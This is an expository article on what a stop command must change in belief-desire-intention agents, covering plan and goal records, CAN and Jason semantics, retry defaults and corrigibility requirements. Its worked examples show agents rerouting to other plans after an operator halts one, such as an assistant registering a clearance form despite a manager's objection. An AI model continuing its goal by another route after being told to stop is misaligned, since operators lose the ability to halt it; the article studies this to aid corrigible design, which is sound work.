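# Interrupting a plan or withdrawing its goal: what a stop command must change in a belief-desire-intention agent

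## Goals, plans and intentions, and the four things a stop command can act on

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to bring about, and what it has decided to do. Programmers use the design for software that must keep pursuing a goal while conditions change, in fields such as logistics and electronic trading. Because the goal and the plan are separate records, a command that halts the plan can leave the goal in place, and the agent may then choose another plan for it. Knowing which record has to change before the agent really stops is relevant to the wider AI safety problem of building agents that accept correction.

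*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "BDI": a philosophical account of human beings as planners, a formal logic that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built around that account, and a large family of programming languages and platforms whose main data structures are named after beliefs, desires and intentions. In a running program, words like "belief" and "intention" refer to stored items that the program reads and updates, and imply nothing about the software's inner life. A stop command works by changing some of those items.

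### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman's philosophical account of intention, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats intentions as elements of larger, partly worked-out plans of action. Bratman argued that intentions about the future have functions that desires and beliefs alone do not. A common alternative reduces intention to desire and belief, so that raising an arm with the intention of hailing a cab is just wanting a cab and believing that raising the arm will get one. On Bratman's account, intentions persist. Someone who has decided to do something will by default not reconsider, which saves time deliberating and lets other people, and the person's own other plans, rely on the decision. Intentions also lead people to look for means. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of someone who intends to fly back to San Francisco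 on Sunday evening and must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Taking the afternoon limousine would conflict with a plan to meet an old friend, so the remaining options are a cab or a bus afterwards. People can still reconsider their intentions. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes the 1987 book to the effect that new information, or a change in what the person wants, may well reopen the matter.

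A year after the book, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the account into an outline for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They considered what happens when the agent has to give up a plan because it no longer believes the plan can work. If the plan was a means to something the agent still intends, the larger plan now has a gap, which would normally set off a new search for means. For example, the traveller whose bus is cancelled but who still intends to fly looks for a cab.

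### The parts of a BDI agent

Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, other agents and itself. In most BDI languages they are a list of simple facts, which the program revises as sensor reports arrive.

In practice, goals take the place of desires. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) reserves the word "goals" for a consistent set of desires to which the agent is committed. An agent might desire to empty the ocean, for example, but that would not be a realistic goal. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020), a survey of the field, separates goals "to be" from goals "to do". A goal to be describes a state of the world, such as one block standing on another, and the agent drops it once it believes the state already holds. A goal to do is a task, and a change in the agent's beliefs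 is generally not enough to remove it. Most BDI languages support one kind or the other.

A plan is a recipe with three parts. The trigger names the goal or event that the plan can respond to, the context condition describes when the plan can be used, and the body lists actions and subgoals. The programmer usually writes plans in advance and stores them in a plan library. Harland and colleagues draw the library as the static part of the architecture, unlike the beliefs, the intentions and the queue of events awaiting a response, which change as the agent runs.

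An agent forms an intention when it adopts a plan for a goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes an intention as covering both the state of affairs that the agent is committed to and the activity under way to reach it. Programs commonly store an intention as a stack, a list in which the newest entry is on top and is handled first. The plan for the original goal is at the bottom. When that plan calls for a subgoal, the agent picks a plan for the subgoal and places it on top, and the plan underneath waits. An agent with several unrelated goals has several stacks, some of which may be suspended, and together they make up its intention structure.

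Goals are harder to locate in a running program than this inventory suggests. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, note that readers may be surprised that goals are not among the key concepts of BDI implementations. Many platforms treat the arrival of a goal as an event, which the agent handles by running a plan. The goal is first held in the event queue and then remains as the purpose of an intention. Other platforms, including GOAL and Jadex, represent goals explicitly.

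### One turn of the execution cycle

Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate the machinery with an agent that has three plans for the goal "go home":

- Plan A, the train, is usable when the agent believes that a train is imminent. Its steps are to walk to the station, check that the train is running on time, catch it, and walk home from the other end.
- Plan B, the bicycle, is usable when it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle. It has one step, which is to cycle home.
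- Plan C, the bus, is always usable. The agent walks to the bus stop, checks that buses are running, catches one and walks home.

Suppose the agent correctly believes that it owns a bicycle, that a train is due, and that it is raining. The cycle then runs as follows.

1. An event occurs: the agent acquires the goal "go home". The event may come from outside, say from a user, or from a plan that the agent is already running.
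2. The agent searches its library for plans whose trigger matches the event. All three match, so all three are *relevant*.
3. It checks the context condition of each relevant plan against its beliefs. Plans A and C pass and are *applicable*. The rain rules out Plan B. Had no plan passed, the event would have failed, and so would any plan that had posted it.
4. It selects one applicable plan. Platforms differ in how they choose, and in many languages the choice is arbitrary or follows the order in which the programmer wrote the plans. Say that the agent selects Plan A. The goal came from outside, so Plan A becomes the bottom of a new intention.
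5. It executes one step of one intention. Here the agent walks to the station.

The cycle then starts again with new information from the sensors. If the agent has other intentions, the next step may belong to one of them; some platforms give each intention a turn. If a step fails, for instance because the trains are late, most platforms have the agent try another applicable plan for the same goal.

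This step-by-step cycle determines when a stop command can take effect. In Harland and colleagues' scheme, the agent handles instructions to abort or suspend something before it selects or executes anything else. But the scheme treats each basic action as indivisible, so an action that has already begun runs to its end, and the command takes effect before the next one starts.

### The goal–plan tree

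The agent's possible courses of action form a tree. The goal, "Go home", is at the top, with Plan A, Plan B and Plan C below it and each plan's steps below that. The train plan has four steps, the bicycle plan has one and the bus plan has four. Any one of the plans is enough to get the agent home, so the branches below the goal are joined by "or". The steps within a plan are joined by "and", because the plan succeeds only if the agent completes all of them.

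Here the tree ends after one layer of plans because every step is a simple action. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that the programmer could instead make a step into a goal with plans of its own. "Catch the train" would then have its own branches, and goals and plans would continue to alternate further down the tree. Harland and colleagues use a deeper example, in which a software assistant helps an office worker, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. The goal "support manuscript submission" has a plan with five subgoals. One of them, obtaining her company's clearance to publish, has its own plan: send a request to Alice's manager, wait for the reply, and confirm that it is positive. The assistant may work on the clearance while tracking Alice's progress with the writing, so two branches of the tree can be active at once.

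"Support manuscript submission" is the root goal of this tree because it serves no higher goal within it. Obtaining clearance is also a goal with its own plan, but the assistant pursues it only because the submission plan requires it. A command to halt "the goal" must therefore specify which level of the tree it applies to.

### Corrigibility

Obedience to a stop command is one part of what AI safety researchers call corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with interventions that its creators see as corrections, even though a rational agent has a default incentive to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. They set four general requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend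 to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about the fault. It must also preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. For a shutdown button, they add five requirements on the agent's utility function, which scores the outcomes of its actions and which it tries to maximise. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It must give no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. It must encourage the agent to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. In all other respects, the agent should maximise the function that its programmers wrote for normal operation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, still measures a new proposal against these five requirements.

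### Four targets

The agent on its way home has started Plan A and is walking to the station. It also has a suspended intention to return a library book. Its operator now sends a command to stop. In *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) allowed for a halt requested by another party as well as one the agent decides on itself, so an outside order is not unusual for these systems. The designer has to decide which record the order changes.

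A stop command can act on the running plan, so that the agent abandons the train journey but keeps "go home" as a goal. It can also act on the goal itself, so that the agent no longer tries to get home by any route, though it may still return the book later.

The command can also act on the agent's commitment to the goal. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. BDI researchers call such a rule a commitment strategy. Suppose the agent is committed to "go home" only as long as its operator wants it there. If the agent learns from a stop command that the operator no longer wants this, the condition for release is met and the agent drops the goal under its own rule.

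Finally, the command can act on the whole intention structure. The agent then drops the journey home, the errand with the library book, and anything else it had under way or on hold.

| Target | What the command removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The running plan | The unfinished steps of that plan and any subgoals under way beneath it | The goal, the other plans for it in the library, and all other intentions |
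| The goal | The goal and every plan under way for it | Other goals and intentions, the agent's beliefs, the plan library, and whatever gave rise to the goal |
| The commitment to the goal | The condition that kept the agent bound to the goal, and through it the goal | The commitment strategy itself, commitments that rest on other conditions, and the plan library |
| The intention structure | Every intention, active or suspended | The agent's beliefs, the plan library, and events still in the queue, which may include goals that have no plan yet |

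The choice of how to stop is separate from the choice of target. Harland and colleagues distinguish three ways to stop. Dropping a goal or plan means stopping work on it with no further action. Aborting it means stopping for good after any clean-up the programmer has specified. Suspending it means stopping, again with clean-up if needed, but keeping the option of resuming. Even when the condition for resuming comes true, the agent first reconsiders whether the task is still worth pursuing. In Alice's case, if travel problems rule out the conference and the assistant drops the submission goal, her manager still has a clearance request to deal with. If the assistant aborts the goal instead, it first cancels the request.

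## What happens when only the plan is stopped

Suppose the operator's command aborts only the train plan. The agent still has the goal "go home", and in many BDI languages it will look for another way home. It follows the same rules that let it cope with a late train, because those rules treat a plan that someone has stopped much like a plan that failed.

### Failing and aborting

Thangarajah and colleagues start by distinguishing failure from aborting, two ways work can end early. An agent that fails was unable to do something that still needs doing, so trying again can be reasonable. Aborting removes the need, whether or not the agent could have finished the work.

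A failure spreads up the goal–plan tree, from an action or subgoal to the plan that contains it and perhaps to the goal above that plan, while an abort spreads down from the aborted goal or plan to everything the agent was doing for it.

An aborted plan fits this distinction awkwardly. As in any abort, the agent gives up the plan and all the work beneath it, however well that work was going. But the need that the plan served belongs to the goal above, and it remains. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent aborting a goal abandon every plan it is executing for that goal, but that an agent aborting only a plan attempt another for the same goal, since there may be better ones.

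Programmers usually want this persistence, since an agent that gave up the first time a train was cancelled would be of little use. Whether the retry is a fault in a stop command depends on what the operator objected to. Halting the train plan is enough if the operator only objected to the agent taking the train, but if the operator didn't want the agent to go home at all, the command should have withdrawn that goal.

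### The rules of CAN

Thangarajah and colleagues specify the behaviour exactly in CAN, an abstract language that captures the common features of a class of working BDI platforms. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues introduced CAN in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002) to combine two aspects of a goal, the declarative (a description of the state sought) and the procedural (a set of plans for reaching it).

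CAN describes a running agent by its beliefs and the program it has yet to execute. Each rule gives the conditions for taking one step and the agent's beliefs and remaining program afterwards. The fallback operator, ▷, matters most here. To execute P₁ ▷ P₂, the agent runs P₁ and runs P₂ only if P₁ fails.

Three rules cover the handling of a new goal:

- Under the *event* rule, the agent replaces the goal with the set Δ of all its relevant plans, each paired with its context condition: {ψ₁: P₁, …, ψₙ: Pₙ}.
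- Under the *select* rule, if the agent's beliefs entail the condition ψᵢ of some plan Pᵢ in Δ, it can replace Δ with Pᵢ ▷ (Δ without Pᵢ).
- Under the *fallback* rule, if P₁ is unfinished and can take no further step, the agent replaces P₁ ▷ P₂ with P₂.

The select rule commits the agent to a plan and, in the same step, stores all the other relevant plans as a reserve, including those whose context conditions are false at the time. The agent tests these conditions again when it falls back on the reserve, so a plan that was unusable at the start may have become usable by the time somebody interrupts the first one.

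With these rules alone, the reserve shrinks each time the agent draws on it. CAN also has a construct, Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f), that refills it. Here φₛ is the success condition, P is a program for achieving the goal, and φ_f is the failure condition, under which the goal is impossible or no longer relevant.

1. If the agent believes φₛ, the goal ends in success. If it believes φ_f, the goal ends in failure.
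2. When the agent first takes up the goal, it turns P into P ▷ P. It runs the first copy and keeps the second as a record of the original program.
3. As long as it believes neither φₛ nor φ_f, it executes the first copy one step at a time.
4. If the first copy comes to an end and the agent still believes neither condition, it takes the stored copy, sets the program back to P ▷ P, and starts again.

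The restart in step 4 applies whether the first copy failed or ran to completion. An agent that carries out every step of a plan and finds that it is still not at home will begin again. The restarts end only when one of the two conditions in step 1 is true, and stopping a plan makes neither true. A designer could write φ_f so that an operator's command makes it true, but that command would then act on the goal or on the agent's commitment to it, not only on the plan.

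### How an agent aborts a plan

The 2007 procedure for aborting a plan has three steps.

1. The agent aborts each active child of the plan, meaning each subgoal that the plan triggered and that the agent is still working on.
2. When no active children are left, it runs the plan's abort-method, which is the clean-up code that the programmer wrote for this case.
3. It reports a plan failure to the parent goal. Unless the agent is aborting that goal as well, it may then choose another applicable plan for it.

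Aborting a plan thus ends in failure, which leaves the need in place. Thangarajah and colleagues build this into the formal version too. They add a construct that wraps a plan together with two clean-up programs, one for failure and one for abort, and translate it into ordinary CAN. In the translation, the agent runs the matching clean-up program, records that the plan is no longer active, and then tests whether "false" is true. This test can never succeed, and its only purpose is to make the wrapped program fail so that the ▷ above it moves on to the reserve.

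The abort-method is optional. If the programmer leaves it out, the agent takes no special action for the plan but still follows its default rules, including any rule about trying an alternative. Writing better clean-up code in the abort-method therefore does not prevent the agent from trying again another way.

Clean-up can involve a good deal of activity, because an abort-method may be any program, including one that sets new goals and selects plans for them in the usual way. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that these methods always finish and that nobody aborts them. They concede that this assumption is pragmatic, since an abort-method may fail in practice, in which case the agent stops executing it by default. The agent may therefore keep acting for some time after an operator tells it to abort, and the scheme provides no way to interrupt the clean-up.

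### The journey home, interrupted

The agent has three plans for going home, called Train, Bicycle and Bus. Its beliefs are the same as before, including the one about rain. "Go home" is a simple event, with no success or failure condition.

1. By the event rule, "go home" becomes {train imminent: Train; not raining and has a bicycle: Bicycle; always: Bus}.
2. The agent selects the train. Its program is now Train ▷ {Bicycle, Bus}, with the two context conditions stored alongside the plans.
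3. It walks to the station. Three steps of the train plan remain.
4. The operator aborts the train plan. The plan has no subgoals under way and no abort-method, so the agent goes straight to the last step of the procedure and the plan fails.
5. By the fallback rule, the program becomes {Bicycle, Bus}.
6. The agent tests the conditions of both plans. Rain rules out the bicycle. The bus plan is always usable, so the program becomes Bus ▷ {Bicycle}.
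7. The agent walks to the bus stop.

Winikoff and Cranefield describe almost the same sequence of events without an operator. In their version, the train plan fails because the trains are late and, when it is raining, the agent switches to the bus. From step 5 onwards, the two sequences are identical. The agent chooses its next plan based on its beliefs and the plans it has in reserve, neither of which contains a record of who stopped the train plan or why.

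The operator might now abort the bus plan as well. If the rain has stopped, the agent cycles home. If it is still raining, "go home" fails and the agent stops, but only because it has no applicable plan left.

The outcome is different if the programmer wrote the goal as Goal(at home, go home, φ_f). When the bus plan fails and the reserve has nothing usable, the restart rule brings back all three plans, including the two that the operator has already halted. If the agent still believes that a train is imminent, it can set off for the station again. (Some platforms avoid this by keeping a list of the plans they have tried.)

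A programmer could add a condition to each plan, such as "the operator has not told me to stop", and have the stop command change the corresponding belief. No plan for going home would then be applicable. But this works only if every plan for the goal carries the condition. A programmer can add a new plan for a goal without touching the code that posts the goal, which Winikoff and Cranefield count among the main strengths of BDI programming. If someone later adds a taxi plan and forgets the condition, the agent could use that plan to go home even after being told to stop.

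### Blocked, failed or aborted

An interruption can reach a plan in three ways, and the agent's next step depends partly on which it was.

Blocking a plan's next action leaves the plan itself in place. An operator might do this by locking the station gate, or a controller might refuse to pass a command to the motors. Under the fallback rule that Thangarajah and colleagues use, being unable to move is enough to make the agent switch directly to its reserve.

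*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) changed this rule in CANPLAN2, an extension of CAN. Under the older rule, an agent could drop its current plan before finding out that it had no better option. In CANPLAN2, the agent moves from P₁ to P₂ only if P₁ cannot take a step and P₂ can. If neither can, it keeps P₁ and waits.

A second rule limits the waiting. CANPLAN2 removes a blocked intention altogether if the intention contains no active declarative goal, which is to say no Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f) that the agent has already begun to pursue. So the way the programmer wrote the goal determines what a block achieves. Take the agent at the bus stop, in the rain, with the operator holding a barrier shut in front of the bus:

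- If "catch the bus" is a plain action and "go home" a plain event, the agent has no usable alternative and no declarative goal. It discards the intention, and opening the barrier later does not bring the journey back.
- If "be on the bus" is a declarative subgoal whose only plan requires an open barrier, the agent waits. When the barrier opens, it boards and travels home. If the rain stops first, the bicycle plan becomes usable, and the agent leaves the bus stop and cycles.
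- If "go home" is itself the declarative goal, the block triggers the restart rule. The bus plan is always usable, so the agent can begin it again, meet the barrier again and restart once more. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that their restart rule can produce overcommitment of this kind, when a goal always has a plan that the agent can execute but none that achieves it.

In the second case the agent's goal is still active, although an observer who saw it standing still might well conclude that it had stopped. The agent needs no new instruction to carry on, only a change in its beliefs about the barrier or the weather.

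A stop command can force a failure by making a step of the plan fail, for example by returning an error to the agent. The agent then runs the plan's failure-method, if it has one, and falls back on the plans held in reserve. In CANPLAN2, a failure is formally a block that never lifts, because the program becomes a test for a condition that is always false.

If the reserve has nothing usable, the goal fails, and so does the plan that needed it. The goal above that plan may have alternatives of its own. In Sardina and Padgham's example, an agent wants to quench its thirst and has adopted the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and has only bottled water. An agent in AgentSpeak, an older BDI language, may drop the whole intention and stay thirsty, while one in the original CAN may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the subgoal and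 buys water. It would also buy water if an operator blocked the soda purchase to stop it from buying a drink.

Sardina and Padgham prove that this retreat happens one level at a time. The agent turns to the alternatives for a higher goal only when every active subgoal beneath it on that branch is stuck and has no alternative. The exception is a subgoal inside a part of the tree that the agent was planning in advance but can find no solution for. The agent therefore keeps as much of what it has already done as it can, and a reroute tends to be the smallest change of course that avoids the obstacle.

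In the 2007 semantics, if one of two parallel branches fails, the agent aborts the other and then fails the plan that contained them. If the operator forces the clearance branch of Alice's submission plan to fail, her assistant may therefore also stop working on the paper, which the operator didn't ask for. The assistant still has the goal of submitting and can pursue it with any other plan it has.

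When a plan is aborted, the agent works through the three-step procedure and arrives at the same fallback as after a failure, but the clean-up differs. In the 2007 version of Alice's case, the plan for obtaining clearance has no failure-method, because the programmer expected it to fail when the manager refuses, which leaves the manager nothing more to deal with. The plan's abort-method cancels the request, which would still be pending with the manager if someone halted the plan by making it fail. Either way, the assistant keeps the goal of getting clearance.

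Sardina and Padgham also list every reason for which a CANPLAN2 agent can give up a declarative goal. The agent may believe that it has achieved the goal or that the failure condition holds. The other reasons all involve a higher goal that this goal served: the agent has achieved or abandoned the higher goal, has found another way to achieve it, or was planning for it in advance and can find no solution. A declarative root goal has no higher goal, so the agent can drop it only if it believes that the goal is achieved or that the failure condition holds. Under CANPLAN2's rules, no sequence of blocked or failed plans, however long, can remove such a goal. The proof does not cover an operator who deletes the intention from outside, because CANPLAN2 has no operation for that.

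### Two systems built to reroute

In two published designs, stopping a plan is meant to cause the reroute. The first comes from Harland and colleagues, who extend Alice's story. Alice is promoted while her assistant is waiting for her manager to reply to a clearance request. Employees at her new level do not need a manager's approval; they only have to register a clearance form.

The clearance plan has an *in-condition*, which must hold for as long as the plan runs, unlike a context condition, which the agent checks only at the start. Alice's promotion makes the in-condition false, so the assistant aborts the plan and cancels the request to the manager. But the goal of obtaining clearance is still active, and the assistant now believes that Alice is senior. This belief makes a second plan applicable, so the assistant registers the form.

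Harland and colleagues ran this case in a prototype of about 1,100 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language. In the trace, the promotion arrives at step 7. At step 8 the assistant cancels the request, while the tracking of the paper continues unaffected until it finishes. The assistant selects the new plan at step 9, carries it out, and has submitted the paper by step 12. In this scenario, the rules produce the behaviour their designers intended. Harland and colleagues leave proofs of general properties to later work.

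The promotion story ends differently in the 2007 paper, where a change in company policy means that Alice already has clearance. The assistant aborts the plan and cancels the request as before, but this time it stops for good instead of looking for another plan, because the goal has succeeded.

In the 2017 semantics, the agent treats a false in-condition and an explicit command to abort the plan alike, because a single test of whether the agent has decided to abort covers both. For example, Alice's assistant might be using the ordinary clearance plan even though she is already senior. If her manager ordered it to abort that plan because the paper contains confidential material, the assistant would cancel the request to the manager, find that the plan for senior staff is applicable, and register the form. The manager objects to publishing the paper, but the order stops only one way of getting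 permission.

The second design uses rerouting for safety. In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2023) attach monitors they call safety shields to an agent's plans. Each shield has a formula that the plan must not violate. In their implementation, the formulas are in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions on a sequence of events using operators such as "always" and "until". The shield checks each command in the plan and any subplans before the agent executes it. If a command would violate the formula, the agent does not execute it, and the plan fails.

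To recover, the agent first restores the earlier situation by undoing what it did under the shielded plan, in reverse order. For physical actions it relies on a list of opposites that the developer supplies, but some actions have no opposite. The agent then takes up the same goal again. To avoid repeating the violation, it records which plans it has tried and at what depth in the intention's stack, and it skips those.

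Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate this with a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover starts at one waypoint and has to inspect barrels there and at another. The quick plan goes through a third waypoint, and a slower plan goes through a fourth. The shield on the quick plan requires the radiation the rover perceives to always be low. If the rover meets high radiation at the third waypoint, the shield detects the violation. The rover then drives back to where it started, and the agent continues the inspection using the slower plan.

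In this example the rover measures the radiation on arrival, so the shield blocks the rest of the plan only after the rover has driven into the contaminated area and been exposed. The evaluation consists of worked cases like this one and measurements of running time, which grew linearly with the number of commands in a shielded plan. It does not measure how often the alternative route is safer.

The shield suits an operator who wants the barrels inspected and the rover kept out of high radiation. An operator who wanted no inspection that day would need a different command, because the shield is designed to return the goal to the agent each time it stops a plan. This cycle ends only when the agent has no untried plan left. The shield does not handle that failure, and the agent uses the developer's recovery plan, if there is one.

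## Which BDI languages retry, and how many routes remain open

A CAN agent keeps its goal when someone stops its plan, but CAN is an abstract language, and the languages used to build working agents differ on this point. Winikoff and Cranefield write that trying another applicable plan is perhaps the most common response to a failed plan, used by many platforms but not all. AgentSpeak and Jason, two of the best-known BDI languages, do not retry by default. In languages that do, even a modest program can leave the agent with a very large number of ways to keep pursuing its goal.

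### Default behaviour in seven languages

The evidence for retrying is strongest for JACK, an industrial platform. Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small goal–plan trees in it and forced every combination of succeeding and failing actions, with the plans in every order. The agent's behaviour matched the retry model exactly. However, JACK retries only for some events. *JACK——AgentManual5 Events*, an online copy of a chapter of the platform's manual, separates BDI events from "normal" events, which get a single, immediate response. Its example of a normal event is a message giving the ball's position, which a football-playing agent receives every second. If the agent's plan for responding to one of these messages fails, looking for an alternative is pointless. JACK represents goals as BDI events, so it does retry them.

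The evidence for GOAL, Jadex and SPARK comes from a survey by Harland and colleagues. They describe a standard behaviour across platforms in which the agent may look for another plan when one fails, and the goal fails once no plans remain. In Jadex, a goal's failure reaches the programmer's code as an exception, which the programmer can catch to specify a retry. In SPARK, the designer can replace the default with meta-level procedures, which handle the agent's other goals and plans. Harland and colleagues give no separate rule for GOAL. They also include Jason in the general pattern, but Jason's designers describe something different, so each language's own papers are a better guide to it than the survey.

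AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao published in 1996, is a clear counterexample. In Sardina and Padgham's soda example, an AgentSpeak agent could drop its whole intention because one step was blocked. Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (2010) formalizes one such case. Under the earlier rules, an agent that found no applicable plan for an event discarded the intention.

Jason is a widely used extension of AgentSpeak. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006), explain that a Jason agent retries a goal only if its programmer has written a plan for when that goal fails.

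| Language | What happens by default after a plan fails | Who decides on a retry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak | The agent may drop the whole intention | Nobody: the language has no retry rule | Sardina and Padgham; Bordini and Hübner |
| Jason | The agent drops the whole intention unless it has a plan for the failure | The programmer, goal by goal | Hübner and colleagues; Bordini and Hübner |
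| JACK | For a goal, the agent tries another applicable plan; for a normal event, it does not | The platform, once the programmer has chosen the type of event | Winikoff and Cranefield; *JACK——AgentManual5 Events* |
| Jadex | The agent may try another plan until none is left | The platform, unless the programmer specifies otherwise | Harland and colleagues |
| GOAL | The same general pattern | No rule specific to GOAL | Harland and colleagues |
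| SPARK | The same general pattern | The platform, or the designer's meta-level procedures | Harland and colleagues |
| CAN | The agent falls back on its reserve of plans, and restarts a declarative goal | The language's rules | Sardina and Padgham |

The claim that most BDI designs keep the goal therefore holds for this group, though the details are well established only for JACK and CAN. It may not hold for every BDI language. In 2APL and its predecessor 3APL, for instance, programmers can write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield leave both languages out of their analysis because such rules can do almost anything.

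All of these defaults concern plans that fail, so they apply to an operator's interruption if it reaches the agent as a failure.

### Jason's goal-deletion plans

Rao's original syntax for AgentSpeak included an event for the deletion of a goal g, written −!g, but Rao never explained what it meant. Jason's designers used it to handle failure. When a plan for g fails, the agent goes through these steps:

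1. It suspends the intention and posts the event −!g, with the intention attached.
2. It searches its library for plans whose trigger is −!g. Jason programmers call these goal-deletion plans.
3. If the library has none, the agent discards the event and the whole intention with it.
4. If it finds one that is applicable, it places that plan on top of the failed one and runs it. When the goal-deletion plan finishes, the agent removes both from the stack.

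If the library has goal-deletion plans for g but none is applicable, a setting in the Jason interpreter determines whether the agent posts the original goal again or drops the intention. If a goal-deletion plan itself fails, the agent drops the intention.

Hübner and colleagues intend goal-deletion plans mainly for clean-up, and despite the name, such a plan need not delete anything. An agent can't undo its actions in the world just by backtracking, so it may have to reverse some of them before trying another way to achieve the goal. The programmer can choose whether to end the plan with a new attempt at the same goal. If there is no goal-deletion plan, the interpreter treats the goal as one the agent should never retry.

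The same interruption can have different results in Jason, depending on the program's goal-deletion plans. Suppose the journey home is a Jason program and the operator makes a step of the train plan fail. If the program has no goal-deletion plan, the agent drops the intention and the journey ends. If it has one that sets "go home" again, the agent looks for another route.

The third result occurs when the goal-deletion plan only cleans up and the goal was a step in a larger plan. The agent removes the failed plan, and the larger plan then continues from its next step. Suppose Alice's assistant were written this way and the operator halted its plan for getting clearance. The assistant would cancel the request to her manager and could then submit the paper without clearance. The programmer has to guard against this, for example by having the larger plan check for clearance before it submits.

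Jason's default can also stop too much. In step 3, the agent discards the whole stack, including the goals beneath the one whose plan failed. If the programmer has written no goal-deletion plan for clearance, an operator who makes the clearance plan fail also ends the submission, even if the assistant could have obtained clearance another way.

### How plan patterns restore persistence

Hübner and colleagues wanted Jason programmers to be able to write goals that outlast a failed plan, without any change to the language. They proposed plan patterns, which are templates that turn ordinary plans into a longer program with the desired kind of persistence.

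The basic pattern makes a goal declarative. It adds a test to the end of each plan, so the plan succeeds only if the agent then believes the goal holds. It also adds a plan that ends the work early if the agent finds the goal is already true. An agent with this pattern still gives up after one failed plan.

A second pattern, Backtracking Declarative Goal, adds one line. For the journey home, it would be:

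`-!go_home : true <- !go_home.`

Whenever a plan for "go home" fails, the agent sets the goal again, whatever else it believes. This restores the retry, but the agent keeps no record of the plans it has tried, so it can choose the same one indefinitely, as under CAN's restart rule. The "exclusive" version of the pattern prevents this. Before starting a plan, the agent records a belief that it has tried that plan, and the plan's context condition then rules it out. The agent therefore tries each route at most once, and may drop the goal without achieving it.

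The strongest pattern, which Hübner and colleagues call blind commitment, adds one more line at the end of the list of plans:

`+!go_home : true <- !go_home.`

This plan is always applicable and only sets the goal again. The agent therefore keeps the goal even when it has no usable way of pursuing it, and drops it only once it believes it is home. Hübner and colleagues consider this commitment too strong for most applications and offer further patterns that let the agent drop the goal under other conditions. In their example of a museum-cleaning robot, they use blind commitment for charging the battery, where giving up would be a mistake.

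Programmers don't write these extra lines by hand. They put a short directive around their plans, and a pre-processor generates the lines before the program runs. An operator therefore needs to see the expanded program to predict the effect of a stop command. Knowing that the agent runs on Jason, or reading only the programmer's original plans, is not enough.

### Goal-based plans

A more recent proposal by Bordini and colleagues attaches every plan to an explicit goal, with a goal condition that describes when that goal is achieved. They published the proposal as an extended abstract in 2020 and also wrote a full version.

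At the start of every cycle, the agent checks the goal conditions in all its intentions and drops any goal whose condition is implied by its beliefs. It works upwards from the bottom of each stack, which saves effort because dropping a goal near the bottom also removes all the plans above it. For example, if a neighbour drives the agent home while it is waiting for a train, the agent drops the goal of travelling home at the next check instead of boarding.

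The published cycle has no corresponding rule for a failed plan. The agent removes an action from the plan before executing it, and no later step checks whether the action worked. Halting a plan also does not make its goal condition true, so the check for achieved goals will not remove the goal. What happens next depends on the platform. Bordini and colleagues built one implementation on Jason and another on ASTRA, a related language.

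The proposal also affects which alternatives an agent can find. A programmer can write plans and reactions inside the plan for a particular goal, and the agent considers them only while pursuing that goal. In the Jason example, an agent invites bids for a task and reacts to bids only while it is collecting them. Dropping a goal therefore removes its reactions. In a conventional BDI program, those reactions are separate plans that can still respond to events after the goal is gone.

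### Counting the paths

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many paths an agent with a retry rule can take. A path is a complete sequence of successful and failed actions that ends with the original goal achieved or abandoned. They were interested in testing, but their method also measures how many routes an interruption leaves open.

Their main model is a uniform tree with d layers of goals. Every goal has j applicable plans. Each plan above the bottom layer has k subgoals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them. Plans in the bottom layer consist of only ℓ actions. S is the number of successful paths and F is the number of failed ones. A goal is written g and a plan p, with a subscript for the layer.

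- **A bottom plan** can succeed in one way and can fail at any of its actions: S(p₀) = 1 and F(p₀) = ℓ.
- **A goal** fails only if all j plans fail, and the agent can try them in any order: F(g_d) = j! × F(p_{d−1})^j.
- **A goal** succeeds if some number of plans fail and the next one works. With i as the number of plans tried, S(g_d) is the sum, for i from 1 to j, of j!/(j−i)! × F(p_{d−1})^(i−1) × S(p_{d−1}).
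- **A plan with subgoals** succeeds only if they all do: S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k.
- **A plan with subgoals** fails at the first action or subgoal that fails: F(p_d) = ℓ + [F(g_d) + ℓ × S(g_d)] × [1 + S(g_d) + … + S(g_d)^(k−1)].

Without failure handling, the agent picks one plan for each goal and cannot try another if that plan fails. The two formulas for goals then reduce to S(g_d) = j × S(p_{d−1}) and F(g_d) = j × F(p_{d−1}).

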